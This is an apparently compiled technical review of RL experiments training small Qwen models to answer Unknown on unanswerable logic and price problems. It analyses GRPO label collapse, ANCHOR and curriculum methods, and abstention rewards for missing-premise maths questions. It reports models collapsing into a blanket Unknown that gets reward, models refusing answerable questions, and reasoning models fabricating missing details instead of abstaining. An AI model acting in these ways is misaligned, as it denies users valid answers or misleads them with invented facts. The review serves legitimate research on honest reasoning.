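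In the paper's example of an unanswerable problem, 14 equations link 15 dishes, but no dish has a stated price. A solver who noticed this could answer Unknown without following any chain. It is unclear how many problems allow this shortcut, because the altered link can lie at different depths.

The dataset has 5,346 training problems, 594 for validation and 594 for testing, and exactly half of them are unanswerable.

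### GraphLI: chains of implications

GraphLI problems give rules and facts about students on a campus and ask whether one can determine if a statement is true. The answer is Yes or No. In one unanswerable example, the statement is that if Clara celebrated a friend's birthday, then Xander had lunch at the cafeteria and David prepared his slides. One rule covers David directly. For Xander, the premises lead from Clara to Alice, Yara, Samuel and then Tina, who voted in the student elections. The proof also requires a rule that if Tina voted, Xander had lunch, but the premises contain only the reverse, that if Xander had lunch, Tina voted. The correct answer is therefore No.

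The researchers set the reasoning depth at 15 and added five irrelevant rules to each problem. Of the 5,316 training problems, 2,702 are answerable and 2,614 are not. The test set has 155 answerable and 145 unanswerable problems.

In this format, the model judges only whether the premises settle a statement, not whether the statement is true or false, so it is unclear how a refuted statement should be labelled. By the wording of the question, the answer should be Yes, because one can conclude that the statement is false. But the researchers define honest reasoning as responding only when the premises entail the conclusion, and abstaining otherwise. If they had negated some conclusions and labelled them by that definition, the unanswerable class would mix False with Unknown, and a model that read the question correctly would be marked wrong on the refuted statements.

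The way they made the unanswerable problems makes it unlikely that the premises refute any of the statements. Each problem starts from premises that prove the statement. Deleting a premise can't turn that proof into a refutation, because any situation that fits all the original premises also fits the remaining ones, and the statement is true in it. Reversing a rule doesn't rule out a refutation in the same way, but the example about Xander, at least, is strictly Unknown. If everything the problem mentions happened, all the premises hold and the statement is true. If everything except Xander's lunch happened, the premises still hold but the statement is false.

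### Collapse on GraphLA

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-1.7B. During training, each model produced five rollouts per question, each up to 6,144 tokens long. The researchers prompted the models to reason in marked steps and, for GraphLA, to write "Unknown" if the information didn't determine the price. The reward combined a correctness check with a term for length. They tried three learning rates.

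The table gives accuracy on GraphLA as a percentage, before and after training.

| Model | Unanswerable items | Answerable items | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 18.9 → 100 | 0.7 → 0 | 9.8 → 50 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 16.8 → 100 | 0 → 0 | 8.4 → 50 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.7 → 100 | 0.7 → 0 | 0.7 → 50 |

The trained models answered Unknown to all 594 test problems, which is complete label collapse. Their precision on Unknown was therefore 50%, the share of unanswerable problems in the test. Overall accuracy rose by 40 to 49 points, which would look like a success without the other two columns.

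The reward inequality predicts that these models would end up always answering Unknown, which earns an average reward of 0.5 here, while always giving a number would have earned them less than 0.004. But the inequality only identifies which answer earns more reward. To see how training reaches that answer, we need to look at individual groups of rollouts.

Suppose that in a group of five responses to an unanswerable problem, one says Unknown and four give numbers. Leaving length aside, the mean reward is 0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.4, so the advantages are

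$$A_{\text{Unknown}} = \frac{1-0.2}{0.4} = +2, \qquad A_{\text{number}} = \frac{0-0.2}{0.4} = -0.5.$$

The update makes Unknown more likely and the four numbers less likely. If all five responses to an answerable problem are wrong numbers, every reward and advantage is 0, and the model learns nothing about how to find the right price. If one of the five is Unknown instead, the rewards are still all 0, so the update doesn't discourage Unknown on a problem where it is wrong. Unknown is discouraged only if at least one rollout in the group has the correct number. If exactly one does, it gets an advantage of +2, and any Unknown in the group gets −0.5.

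Such groups were rare. If every answerable problem had the same 0.7% chance of success per attempt, about 3% of groups would contain a correct number. Qwen3-0.6B didn't solve any of the 297 answerable test problems before training. For unanswerable problems, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct's starting rate of 18.9% implies that about 65% of groups contained at least one correct Unknown. So at the start, roughly two thirds of the unanswerable problems trained this model to write Unknown, while almost none of the answerable ones trained it not to.

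Unknown's average reward minus a number's is 1 on an unanswerable problem and, with these success rates, −0.007 on an answerable one. Under Bottman and Oblomkov's formula, the push towards Unknown is therefore about 150 times as strong as the push away from it when Unknown is equally frequent on both kinds of problem. The imbalance then grows, because as the model writes Unknown more often, it attempts fewer numbers, and fewer correct ones are left to reward. Once all five rollouts answer Unknown on every problem, correctness no longer produces any advantage, and the model keeps answering Unknown.

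By contrast, none of the four models in Shi and colleagues' maths experiments collapsed when half of the training problems were unanswerable. This is most likely because the models could solve many of the answerable problems, so when they refused one, there was often a correct rollout that scored higher.

Shi and colleagues also used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), and the GraphLA researchers argue that the signal is missing only in algorithms like GRPO that compare rollouts within a group. Switching to PPO would probably not have been enough to fix the GraphLA models. If a model always fails on a type of problem, PPO's second network should also estimate a reward of about 0, so another reward of 0 again provides almost no signal.

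### What the length term changes

The claim that five wrong numbers produce no update depends on how the reward treats length. The GraphLA researchers took their length term from Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, who trained a small model to keep its reasoning to a requested number of tokens. That work uses one formula for an exact length and another for a maximum length, and the GraphLA researchers don't specify which they adopted. With their settings, a target of 4,096 tokens and a coefficient of 0.0002, the two formulas for a response of $n$ tokens would be

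$$r_{\text{exact}} = c - 0.0002\,|4096-n|, \qquad r_{\text{max}} = c \cdot \text{clip}\big(0.0002\,(4096-n)+0.5,\; 0,\; 1\big),$$

where $c$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and "clip" keeps the value between 0 and 1. (The 0.5 is Aggarwal and Welleck's own setting.)

The example holds with the maximum-length formula, which gives every wrong answer 0, but not with the exact-length formula. Under the exact-length formula, five wrong numbers in responses of 1,000, 1,500, 2,000, 2,500 and 3,000 tokens would earn between −0.62 and −0.22. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which inflates these small differences into advantages from −1.41 to +1.41. The model would then get a strong update on an answerable problem, but it would learn only to write longer wrong answers.

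The researchers mention a maximum target length and the aim of preventing overlong responses, which suggests the maximum-length formula. But they also say that GRPO collapses when negative rewards dominate early training, which suggests the exact-length formula, because only that formula can produce a negative reward.

Both length formulas push the model towards Unknown, because a correct answer always earns more than a wrong one within the 6,144-token limit. But they favour different kinds of Unknown response. The maximum-length formula gives a correct response full reward up to about 1,600 tokens and only half at 4,096, so it would favour a quick Unknown over one that followed a long search through the equations. The exact-length formula would favour the longer response, though it cannot distinguish a real search from padding.

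### Amplified or instilled?

Training raised the rate at which Qwen3-1.7B correctly answered Unknown from 0.7% to 100%. This looks at first like a new ability, though researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning can give a model new abilities or only makes it use existing ones more reliably.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that current reinforcement learning mostly makes models more likely to find solutions that were already within reach of their base models. They gave models many attempts at each problem and counted it as solved if any attempt succeeded. The trained models did better than their base models with one attempt, but the base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On the undergraduate problems in Minerva, a 32B base model solved about 9 percentage points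 more of the problems in 128 attempts than its trained version did.

By this standard, answering Unknown was an existing behaviour. Qwen3-1.7B's 0.7% corresponds to two correct answers on 297 unanswerable problems. If the chance were the same on every problem, the model would answer Unknown at least once on 58% of them with 128 attempts at each, and on practically all of them with 1,024. These estimates are rough because they rest on only two answers, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1% to 2.4%. It was presumably above zero, though, because GRPO can only reinforce an answer that the model produces.

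But this test can't distinguish recognising an unanswerable problem from writing Unknown at random. A model that wrote Unknown on a random 0.7% of attempts would eventually "solve" every unanswerable problem. Yue and colleagues knew that lucky guesses could inflate their own counts, so they read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems in GSM8K. The base model had solved 25 of these, 24 of them with at least one sound solution. It would help to read the reasoning behind Qwen3-1.7B's two correct Unknowns in the same way, and to count how often it wrote Unknown on answerable problems before training. If that rate was also about 0.7%, the model started with no ability to tell the two kinds of problem apart. Its answers after training certainly showed none. Training made the model write Unknown more often, but there is no evidence that it taught or strengthened the ability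 to judge when to do so.

### Why Unknown won

The other two models fit an existing account of how training narrows a model's behaviour. Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, trained models on competition maths and found a winner-take-all effect. Problems that the base model could already solve fairly often supplied most of the learning signal and improved further, while problems with rare solutions got worse. In their analysis, an update based on response $y$ to problem $x$ changes the log-probability of another response $y'$ to another problem $x'$ by approximately

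$$\Delta \log \pi(y'|x') \approx \eta\, K(x,x',y,y')\, A(x,y).$$

Here $\pi$ is the probability that the model assigns to a response, $\eta$ is the learning rate, $A$ is the advantage, and $K$ measures how similar the gradients of the two responses are. Updates on other problems can therefore make a correct response less likely. If the model rarely samples that response, there are few updates on the response itself to counteract this.

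One of their examples resembles the choice between a number and Unknown. Qwen2.5-Math models can solve problems either by writing code or by reasoning in ordinary language. Ordinary language was more accurate on the training problems and largely displaced code during training, even on Minerva, where code had been more accurate. The 7B model's accuracy per attempt on Minerva still rose from 12% to 29%, but the share of problems it could solve in 256 attempts fell from 67% to 61%.

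On GraphLA, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-0.6B started with 17% to 19% accuracy on unanswerable problems and under 1% on answerable ones. The unanswerable problems were therefore easier, and during training both models came to use the method that worked on them for all problems.

Qwen3-1.7B's result is harder to explain, because the model started at 0.7% accuracy on both answerable and unanswerable problems. At that rate, one pass through the training set would have produced about 90 correct Unknowns and about 90 correct numbers, so an initial advantage can't explain why Unknown became the dominant answer.

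$K$ probably explains this. "Unknown" is the same answer on every unanswerable problem, so the model could improve on those problems just by writing that word more often. Rewarding it on one problem makes it more likely on thousands of others, including answerable ones. A numerical answer such as 40 dollars is wrong for most other problems, so rewarding it helps elsewhere only by improving the model's skill at working through the equations. That skill raises the success rate slowly. If each step of a nine-step chain succeeds independently, an overall success rate of 0.7% means that the model gets each step right about 57% of the time, and raising this to 62% would lift the overall rate only to 1.4%.

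GRPO's clipping rule and its penalty for drifting from the original model offered little protection here. Raising an answer's probability from 0.7% to 100% requires a divergence of at least $\ln(1/0.0067) \approx 5$. With the researchers' coefficient of 0.001, the minimum penalty is 0.005, while the average reward rises by almost 0.5. Nguyen and colleagues found that clipping limited changes on problems in the training batch but not on other problems, where violations of the limit grew steadily.

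Their own solution was to train only on problems where the model's most likely response is wrong, and to penalise it for forgetting what the original model could do. With this method, the 7B model solved 72% of the Minerva problems within 256 attempts, more than either the base model or the GRPO version. On GraphLA, this method would remove an unanswerable problem from training as soon as Unknown became the model's most likely answer, which should slow the collapse. It wouldn't help with answerable problems on which all five rollouts fail. For those, the GraphLA researchers tried training on easier problems first and inserting correct solutions into the groups.

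### Three outcomes on GraphLI

The same algorithm gave very different results on GraphLI. The last column is the sum of the two unrounded accuracies. A model that always gives a readable Yes or No but can't tell the two kinds of item apart has a sum of about 100, whichever answer it gives more often.

| Model | Unanswerable items | Answerable items | Overall | Sum of the two accuracies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
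| Qwen3-1.7B | 42 → 84 | 52 → 73 | 47 → 78 | 94 → 157 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 48 → 50 | 20 → 72 | 33 → 61 | 68 → 121 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 59 → 39 | 41 → 61 | 49 → 50 | 99 → 100 |

The answer format probably explains why no model collapsed. With only two possible answers, a model that guesses is right half the time, so about 94% of its groups of five contain both right and wrong answers. Nearly every problem, including the answerable ones, therefore gives it some signal.

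The format also removes the incentive to prefer the unanswerable label. In GraphLA, a model had to find the right number to get any reward on an answerable problem. In GraphLI, it only has to write Yes, so $q$ in the reward inequality is 1, just above the threshold of 0.97. A model that cannot tell which items are answerable therefore does very slightly better by always answering Yes.

Qwen3-1.7B clearly learned something about which items are unanswerable. It gained 31 points overall and improved on both answerable and unanswerable items. If all its answers after training were readable, it answered No on 122 of the 145 unanswerable items and 42 of the 155 answerable ones, a precision of 74%. The researchers nevertheless judge its final performance to be low, and they describe GRPO's updates on GraphLI as noisy, without clear signs of consistent learning, especially for this model.

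This improvement may also have been amplification. Suppose the original model occasionally searched through the rules properly and otherwise guessed. A proper search always leads to the right answer and a guess only half the time, so proper searches would get a higher average advantage and become more common. Counting successes over many attempts can't test this, because a model that guesses randomly between Yes and No has a 97% chance of being right at least once in five attempts. One would have to read the model's reasoning from before and after training.

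For Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the result is hardly a trade, because its answers were unrelated to whether the item was answerable, both before and after training. Before training, it answered No on 59% of the unanswerable items and failed to answer Yes on 59% of the answerable ones. Afterwards, both figures were 39%. Training only shifted its preference from No to Yes. Precision on No was 48% both times, the same as the share of unanswerable items. The model's earlier score on unanswerable items didn't reflect an ability to recognise them, so the 20-point drop doesn't mean that it lost one.

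Qwen3-0.6B's accuracy on unanswerable items stayed flat, but its answers became somewhat informative. After training, it answered No on 50% of the unanswerable items and at most 28% of the answerable ones, and its precision on No was at least 62%.

### Sampling error and formatting

With about 150 items of each kind, an accuracy near 50% has a margin of error of 8 points at the 95% confidence level. The difference between two such accuracies has a margin of about 11 points if we treat the two tests as independent. Qwen3-0.6B's two-point rise on unanswerable items is therefore compatible with anything from a loss of 9 points to a gain of 13. All the other changes in the table's two accuracy columns are larger than the margin. These margins account only for the choice of test items. Training the same model again could give a different result, and the researchers report a single figure for each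 model and class, so we can't tell how much results vary between runs.

Formatting accounts for part of the gains. Before training, Qwen3-0.6B scored 33% on questions where a coin toss would score 50%, probably because many of its responses contained no readable Yes or No. If its readable answers were no better than guesses, about a third of its responses were unreadable. Fixing the format alone would then have raised its accuracy to 50%, accounting for 17 of the 28 points it gained. By the same reasoning, formatting accounts for only 3 of the 31 points gained by Qwen3-1.7B, which started at 47%.

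Those estimates are low, because formatting explains more of the gain if the readable answers were already better than guesses. Formatting could explain all of Qwen3-1.7B's improvement only if half of its original responses to unanswerable items and 29% of those to answerable ones were unreadable. Those shares are large, but they are hard to dismiss because the model got only 0.7% of the unanswerable items right on GraphLA, while the smaller Qwen3 model got 17%. One possible reason for the low score is that Qwen3-1.7B often reached the token limit before it gave an answer. Counting the unreadable and unfinished responses from before training would show how much of its gain on GraphLI came from better judgment about undecided items.

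## Easier problems first and inserted correct solutions

Plain GRPO failed on GraphLA because the models almost never produced a correct price that the reward could reinforce. Liu, Dhole and colleagues (2025), who built both GraphLA and GraphLI, tested three remedies in *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning*: imitation before GRPO, easier problems before the hard ones, and a correct worked solution inserted into every group of rollouts. They did not change the label balance of the target problems, so about half were still unanswerable. Imitation before GRPO helped little. The other two methods produced models that could tell answerable problems from unanswerable ones, though not at every model size.

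### How each method works

The first method trains the model to imitate worked solutions with SFT, then trains it with GRPO. A program writes the solutions using depth-first search, which follows one branch of the problem to its end before backing up to try the next. The program uses every equation or rule and explores the route to the answer last, so even the solutions to problems that have an answer demonstrate the exhaustive search needed to justify Unknown.

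The second method runs GRPO on an easier dataset and then on the target one. Easy GraphLA problems have five dishes instead of 15 and prices of $5 to $20 instead of $10 to $50. Easy GraphLI problems have a reasoning depth of 2 to 5 instead of 15. The method needs no worked solutions, only easier problems that the model sometimes gets right. With five dishes, the longest chain has four equations. A model that gets each step right 57% of the time would solve about 0.7% of nine-step chains but 11% of four-step chains, and on the four-step chains about 43% of its groups of five would contain a correct price. If practice on short chains raised its reliability per step to 95%, it would solve 63% of nine-step chains.

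The third method, ANCHOR, adds the worked solution to the five rollouts for each question, and GRPO treats it as a sixth rollout. It ends in a price if the problem has an answer and in Unknown if it doesn't. This adds a term to GRPO's gradient:

$$\frac{\hat A^\star}{G\,|y^\star|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y^\star|}\alpha_t\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta\left(y^\star_t\mid x,\,y^\star_{<t}\right)$$

Here $y^\star$ is the inserted solution to question $x$, $|y^\star|$ is its length in tokens, $\hat A^\star$ is its advantage, and $G$ is the group size, now six. The gradient of $\log\pi_\theta$ is the change in the model's weights that makes the solution's next token more likely, and SFT follows the same direction. The factor $\alpha_t$ is the token's current probability divided by its probability when the batch was sampled, but it becomes 0 once that ratio exceeds 1.2.

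If all five sampled answers are wrong, plain GRPO would give no training signal (leaving the length term aside). With the inserted solution, the mean reward is 1/6, so the solution gets an advantage of +2.24 and each wrong answer gets −0.45. If the wrong answers were all Unknown, the update trains the model against answering Unknown on that problem.

As the number of correct rollouts rises from zero to five, the inserted solution's advantage falls from 2.24 to 1.41, 1.00, 0.71, 0.45 and finally 0. The model therefore imitates the solution most strongly on problems where all its rollouts fail, and not at all where they all succeed. If it answers Unknown to every problem, the unanswerable problems produce no update and each answerable one pushes it away from Unknown, so training no longer settles into always answering Unknown.

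The usual penalty for drifting from the original model can't do the same job, for a reason that Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, worked out. Let $\sigma(v)$ be the probability that the model attempts an answer instead of abstaining, where $v$ is the log-odds, and let $v_0$ be the original model's log-odds. The penalty pulls $v$ back with a force proportional to

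$$\sigma(v)\,\bigl(1-\sigma(v)\bigr)\,(v-v_0),$$

and the factor $\sigma(v)(1-\sigma(v))$ also multiplies the gradient of the expected reward. When the model attempts an answer once in a thousand times, that factor is about 0.001, so both forces have nearly vanished. For an inserted solution that gives an answer, the corresponding factor is $1-\sigma(v)$, the derivative of $\log\sigma(v)$, which is then close to 1.

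### Accuracy on each label

Each cell gives accuracy on unanswerable items, then on answerable items, as percentages.

| Dataset | Training | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GraphLA | GRPO alone | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 |
| GraphLA | SFT alone | 100 / 8 | 32 / 4 | 100 / 33 |
| GraphLA | SFT, then GRPO | 98 / 5 | 100 / 5 | 100 / 23 |
| GraphLA | Easier problems first | 89 / 99 | 100 / 0 | 99 / 95 |
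| GraphLA | ANCHOR | 92 / 39 | 98 / 23 | 99 / 99 |
| GraphLA | ANCHOR and easier problems | 100 / 98 | 97 / 29 | 100 / 99 |
| GraphLI | GRPO alone | 39 / 61 | 50 / 72 | 84 / 73 |
| GraphLI | SFT alone | 46 / 61 | 54 / 47 | 50 / 47 |
| GraphLI | SFT, then GRPO | 0 / 100 | 60 / 56 | 63 / 66 |
| GraphLI | Easier problems first | 83 / 95 | 86 / 88 | 99 / 83 |
| GraphLI | ANCHOR | 79 / 77 | 79 / 86 | 73 / 98 |
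| GraphLI | ANCHOR and easier problems | 63 / 99 | 92 / 95 | 92 / 93 |

The most striking result came from Qwen3-1.7B on GraphLA. Its accuracy started under 1% on both kinds of item, and after training with ANCHOR it answered 295 of 297 correctly on each. Training on easier problems first worked almost as well.

After imitation (SFT) alone, Qwen3-1.7B solved a third of the answerable GraphLA problems, but after subsequent GRPO it solved fewer than a quarter. The drop is too large to be explained by the random choice of test items, and it is some evidence against the idea that GRPO fails only because it lacks correct prices to learn from. If the model had the same 33% chance of solving every problem, 87% of its GRPO groups would have contained a correct price.

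Perhaps the model always solved the short chains and never the long ones, so few groups contained both right and wrong answers. The length term could also be the cause. If the reward used the maximum-length formula, which favours short correct responses, GRPO might have trained the model to end its search early. Accuracy by chain length, before and after GRPO, would help separate these explanations, but Liu and colleagues don't report it.

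On GraphLI, the same procedure left Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct answering Yes to every item, so it never recognised an unanswerable one. This is the opposite of the collapse on GraphLA. Chance may have decided which answer the model converged on, because after SFT it was barely better than guessing, and the reward favours Yes only very slightly for such a model.

Training on easier problems first gave higher overall accuracy than ANCHOR in four of the six comparisons, so the table gives limited support to Liu and colleagues' description of ANCHOR as robust and training on easier problems as fragile. The four were Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on GraphLA, where the gap was 28 points, and all three models on GraphLI, where two of the gaps are small enough to be due to chance. ANCHOR's clearest advantage was with Qwen3-0.6B on GraphLA, where easier problems didn't help at all.

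Even there, ANCHOR's success was modest. Qwen3-0.6B got 98% of the unanswerable items right but only 23% of the answerable ones. It had evidently learned to find some prices, and it almost never invented one for an unanswerable problem. But if it answered Unknown on all the answerable items it missed, its precision on Unknown was 56%, barely above the 50% of a collapsed model, so its Unknown would have been a poor guide to whether a problem had an answer.

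After training on easier problems first, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct made the opposite kind of error on GraphLA. It missed 32 of the 297 unanswerable items and only 3 of the answerable ones, so at least about 99% of its Unknown answers were correct.

Combining the two methods gave the best result in some cases, but it lowered Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct's accuracy on unanswerable GraphLI items, which was 83% with easier problems alone, 79% with ANCHOR alone and 63% with both. Compared with ANCHOR alone, the combination made the model much less likely to call a problem unanswerable, but its precision on No rose from at least 77% to at least 99%, and its overall accuracy rose by 3 points. Compared with easier problems alone, the combination lost 20 points on unanswerable items and gained only 5 on answerable ones.

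### Which easier problems help

Liu and colleagues also tried an easier GraphLA dataset with eight dishes instead of five. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct couldn't learn the eight-dish problems in the first stage, so that stage did nothing to prepare it for the second, and it failed completely. Qwen3-1.7B succeeded with either version and learned faster after the eight-dish one.

Before training, both models solved only 0.7% of the answerable problems in the full-sized test, so that score would not have been enough to tell which of them could start with eight dishes. Tests on smaller problems would have been more informative. Qwen3-1.7B did best of the three models on small answerable problems and recognised a moderate share of the small unanswerable ones, while the other two did poorly at every size.

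Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, found that even problems a model can learn may teach it the wrong thing. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to find a path from the centre of a star-shaped graph to a given endpoint. On graphs with ten branches of ten nodes, the model's success rate was zero and stayed there under four reinforcement learning methods. Mixing in an equal number of graphs with five branches of five nodes made the task learnable, with no change to the algorithm. A model trained only on the smaller graphs solved about 65% of the larger ones.

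Two other kinds of easy graph didn't help. With two branches of five nodes, the model learned to try two branches and then answer. With five branches of two nodes, it learned to look up the endpoint in the list of connections, and it never learned to back up from a wrong branch. In both cases it solved the easy half of the training set and failed the rest. The task has no Unknown label, but a model that stops after two branches can't establish that no route exists, which it would need to do to answer Unknown. Easy undecided problems would have to be small but still require the search.

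*Cog-DRIFT* (2026) takes a related approach to hard problems in general, rewriting them in simpler forms and adjusting the mix as the model improves. It reports that up to 18.9% of the hard problems became solvable during training.

Rewarding intermediate steps did not replace the need for easier problems in either study. Two of the methods that Prakash and Buvanesh tried estimate a step's value from how often continuations from it succeed, so when no continuation succeeds, they rate every step as equally worthless. Liu and colleagues tried to avoid relying on successful continuations by checking intermediate prices against the correct ones, having a language model judge the steps, and using measures of the model's uncertainty. They found none of these effective at any model size on either dataset. Proof-R1's step checks helped on ProverQA, but its models could already solve many of those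 problems.

### Label shares and success rates

Half of the GraphLA training problems were unanswerable in all of these runs, yet Qwen3-1.7B ended at 100/0 with plain GRPO and at 99/99 with ANCHOR. Balancing answerable and unanswerable problems is therefore not enough to teach a model when to answer Unknown. The model probably also needs a way to reach correct determinate answers, so that working a problem out can earn more reward than a default answer.

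The GraphLA results can't fully establish this, because both successful methods changed something else. The easier dataset presumably contained unanswerable problems, which gave the model practice at recognising them, and ANCHOR's inserted solutions included examples of both labels. A cleaner test would insert solutions only for answerable problems and check whether the model still learned to distinguish them from unanswerable ones.

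Bottman and Oblomkov come closer to isolating the success rate. In their task, the default answer is DERIVABLE, which earns a reward of $b$ even without a proof. On an underivable goal, the correct answer earns $r$ only if the model also gives a valid list of everything that does follow. If the model succeeds in a fraction $p$ of its attempts, trying earns more on average than answering DERIVABLE without a proof when $pr > b$. The labels are reversed compared with GraphLA, since UNDERIVABLE is the answer that requires work and the model collapses towards the determinate answer, DERIVABLE.

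At $r/b = 1.39$, a model that began with $p = 0.66$ had $pr/b = 0.92$, which is below the threshold. After 160 steps, it recognised only 20% to 47% of the underivable goals in three runs. The researchers then took the same starting model and first trained it with rewards only for answers with valid supporting work, which raised $p$ to 0.77 and $pr/b$ to 1.07. After they trained this model with the original payoffs, it recognised 78% to 82% of the underivable goals.

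That preliminary phase also taught the model to handle derivable goals more consistently, so it didn't change only $p$ either. Bottman and Oblomkov addressed this more directly with a control experiment that replaced the check on the model's work with a lottery. The lottery rewarded UNDERIVABLE at random, with a probability equal to the starting success rate, so the expected reward was the same at the start but couldn't rise as the model improved. In nine matched pairs of runs below the threshold, all the lottery runs collapsed, while in five of the checked runs the model ended up recognising at least 60% of underivable goals. This is good evidence that getting better at the harder answer can prevent a collapse, even with the same problems and initial incentives.

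A model can learn to stop answering even when every training problem is answerable. Bottman and Oblomkov trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on grade-school maths, giving 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and a penalty for a wrong answer. When the model answered, it was right 70% of the time. With a penalty of about 9, answering is worthwhile only above 90% accuracy, and the model stopped answering in both runs. With a penalty of about 3, the threshold is 75%. The model was slightly below that but kept answering in the single run at this setting. They attribute this to its accuracy rising early enough to prevent it from settling into abstention.

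Che and colleagues saw the same kind of collapse in a 1.5B model trained with a penalty for wrong answers. Within ten updates, it stopped answering questions that it could still solve. So besides being within the model's reach, correct answers have to earn a higher reward than the default, and the model has to keep attempting the questions long enough to receive that reward.

### Larger models, other text and the role of imitation

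As of October 2026, no one appears to have published a replication of ANCHOR or a test of it on larger models. The original experiments used three Qwen models with at most 3 billion parameters each. Liu and colleagues expect the main trends to hold for larger models and argue that testing them would add too little to justify the cost. However, which method did better on GraphLA depended on the model, which is a reason for caution.

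A larger model would start with a higher success rate, so the collapse might disappear on problems of this size and return on harder ones. There is little evidence on the effect of scale. Che and colleagues made one run with a 7B model, which eventually resumed answering after a collapse, as their theory predicts. *Ask, Condition or Abstain* (2026) reports gains in two model families, Qwen3 and Llama, on problems with a missing premise, but it uses a different reward.

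Another limit is that both datasets were generated from templates, and the models were trained and tested on problems from the same generator. Liu and colleagues did not test them on FOLIO or ProofWriter. To recognise an unanswerable GraphLA problem, a model only has to establish that no chain of equations connects the dish to a stated price. On ProofWriter, it would have to rule out proofs of both the statement and its negation. Qwen3-1.7B's 99% accuracy on more price problems doesn't show whether it learned a general habit of searching before it answers Unknown or a routine for chains of prices.

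Reinforcement learning alone also can't explain ANCHOR's gains, since the inserted solutions show the model what to write, including when to write Unknown. Imitation alone doesn't explain them either, because SFT on the same kind of worked solutions got Qwen3-1.7B to only 33% on answerable GraphLA items, compared with 99% for ANCHOR. The combination seems to add a contrast between the correct solution and the model's own mistakes. But the method needs a full solution for every training problem, which is easy to produce when a program generated the problem and much harder when people wrote the text.

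Two later methods use correct solutions as hints. *POPE* (2026) gives the model the beginning of a correct solution to a hard problem and rewards it for finishing, but doesn't train it to reproduce that beginning. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) adjusts how much of the solution to reveal so that the model succeeds at a chosen rate, since the training signal is strongest when about half the rollouts are correct. Both methods were designed for hard problems in general, but they would suit GraphLA well because the first part of an exhaustive search need not reveal whether the problem has an answer. The model would still have to finish the search and determine whether to write Unknown.

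## Rewards designed for questions with missing premises

On GraphLA, the models fell back on Unknown because they almost never found a correct price. Reasoning models that are good at maths tend to make the opposite mistake, supplying a missing condition and giving an answer. During 2026, three groups designed rewards to discourage this, and a fourth studied the effect of giving a model a fixed reward for saying that it is uncertain. Most of their tasks are maths problems, and some bear little resemblance to predicting a formal Unknown. But unlike the logic studies, these experiments vary the reward for abstaining and the share of unanswerable questions.

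### Noticing a missing premise and answering anyway

When a model answers an unanswerable question, it may have failed to detect the missing premise, or it may have detected it and answered anyway. In the second case, training only has to teach the model to act on what it already detects.

In *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) looked for signs that five reasoning models with 7 to 14 billion parameters notice missing information. They used the competition problems that Shi and colleagues had edited to be unanswerable, and told the models to reply "I don't know" if information was missing. The models did so on 17% to 54% of the problems. Otherwise they either made up the missing detail, such as a $9.99 handling charge, or repeated the same reasoning until they ran out of tokens.

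The researchers then interrupted the failed attempts at various points and asked for an immediate answer. In more than half of the attempts that had run out of tokens, the model answered "I don't know" at least once. But a long attempt gives the model many chances to say this, and the count covers only unanswerable problems. The models could also often explain why a problem was unanswerable, but the researchers had already told them it was when asking for the explanation.

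Better evidence comes from linear probes trained to tell answerable problems from unanswerable ones using a model's internal activations. By the end of the reasoning, most probes were right more than 80% of the time. The researchers also used a probe to decide when to interrupt a model and steer it towards abstaining. Abstention rose by 24 to 53 points across the five models, while accuracy on answerable problems changed by between −2.5 and +0.7 points. This was done without changing the models' weights, so the models already had much of the information they needed to abstain.

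*Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured separately whether a model's reasoning recognised that something was missing and whether its final answer abstained. A language model judged both for each response. The models were tested on maths problems with a missing premise and on four parts of AbstentionBench, which cover history, maths, science and medical diagnosis.

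Before training, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B identified the missing premise in 45% of the unanswerable questions but abstained on only 19%. Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking identified it in 53% and abstained on 21%. The models therefore answered 27% to 32% of the questions despite identifying the missing premise. They didn't identify it in about half of the questions, and they would still get those wrong even if they abstained whenever they identified a missing premise.

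### Judging before solving

Gu and colleagues first trained both models with GRPO and a simple reward. On an unanswerable question, abstaining earns 1 and answering earns 0. On an answerable one, a correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer 0 and abstaining −1. Needless abstention (abstaining on an answerable question) therefore scores lower than a wrong answer, whereas a penalty on bluffing would score wrong answers below abstention. The training problems included both answerable and unanswerable questions, but the paper doesn't report the proportion of each.

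Their own method, Judge-Then-Solve, makes the model begin its reasoning with a verdict on whether the question is answerable. If the verdict is no, the model must stop and abstain. The model learns this format by imitating 1,091 examples and then trains with GRPO. A response earns 1 for the right format and another 1 if its ending matches its verdict. The simple reward is added only if the response meets both conditions, and failed responses gain or lose up to 0.1 for their length.

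The table shows percentages. "Prompting" means that the untrained model received an instruction to check for missing information first.

| Model | Method | Unanswerable: notices | Unanswerable: abstains | Answerable: gives an answer | Correct when it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 14B | Untrained | 45.3 | 18.6 | 100 | 91.8 |
| DeepSeek 14B | Prompting | 56.5 | 52.7 | 99.6 | 89.1 |
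| DeepSeek 14B | Simple reward | 64.7 | 52.7 | 99.4 | 90.3 |
| DeepSeek 14B | Judge-Then-Solve | 88.7 | 88.5 | 92.4 | 86.8 |
| Qwen3 30B | Untrained | 52.9 | 21.1 | 100 | 97.5 |
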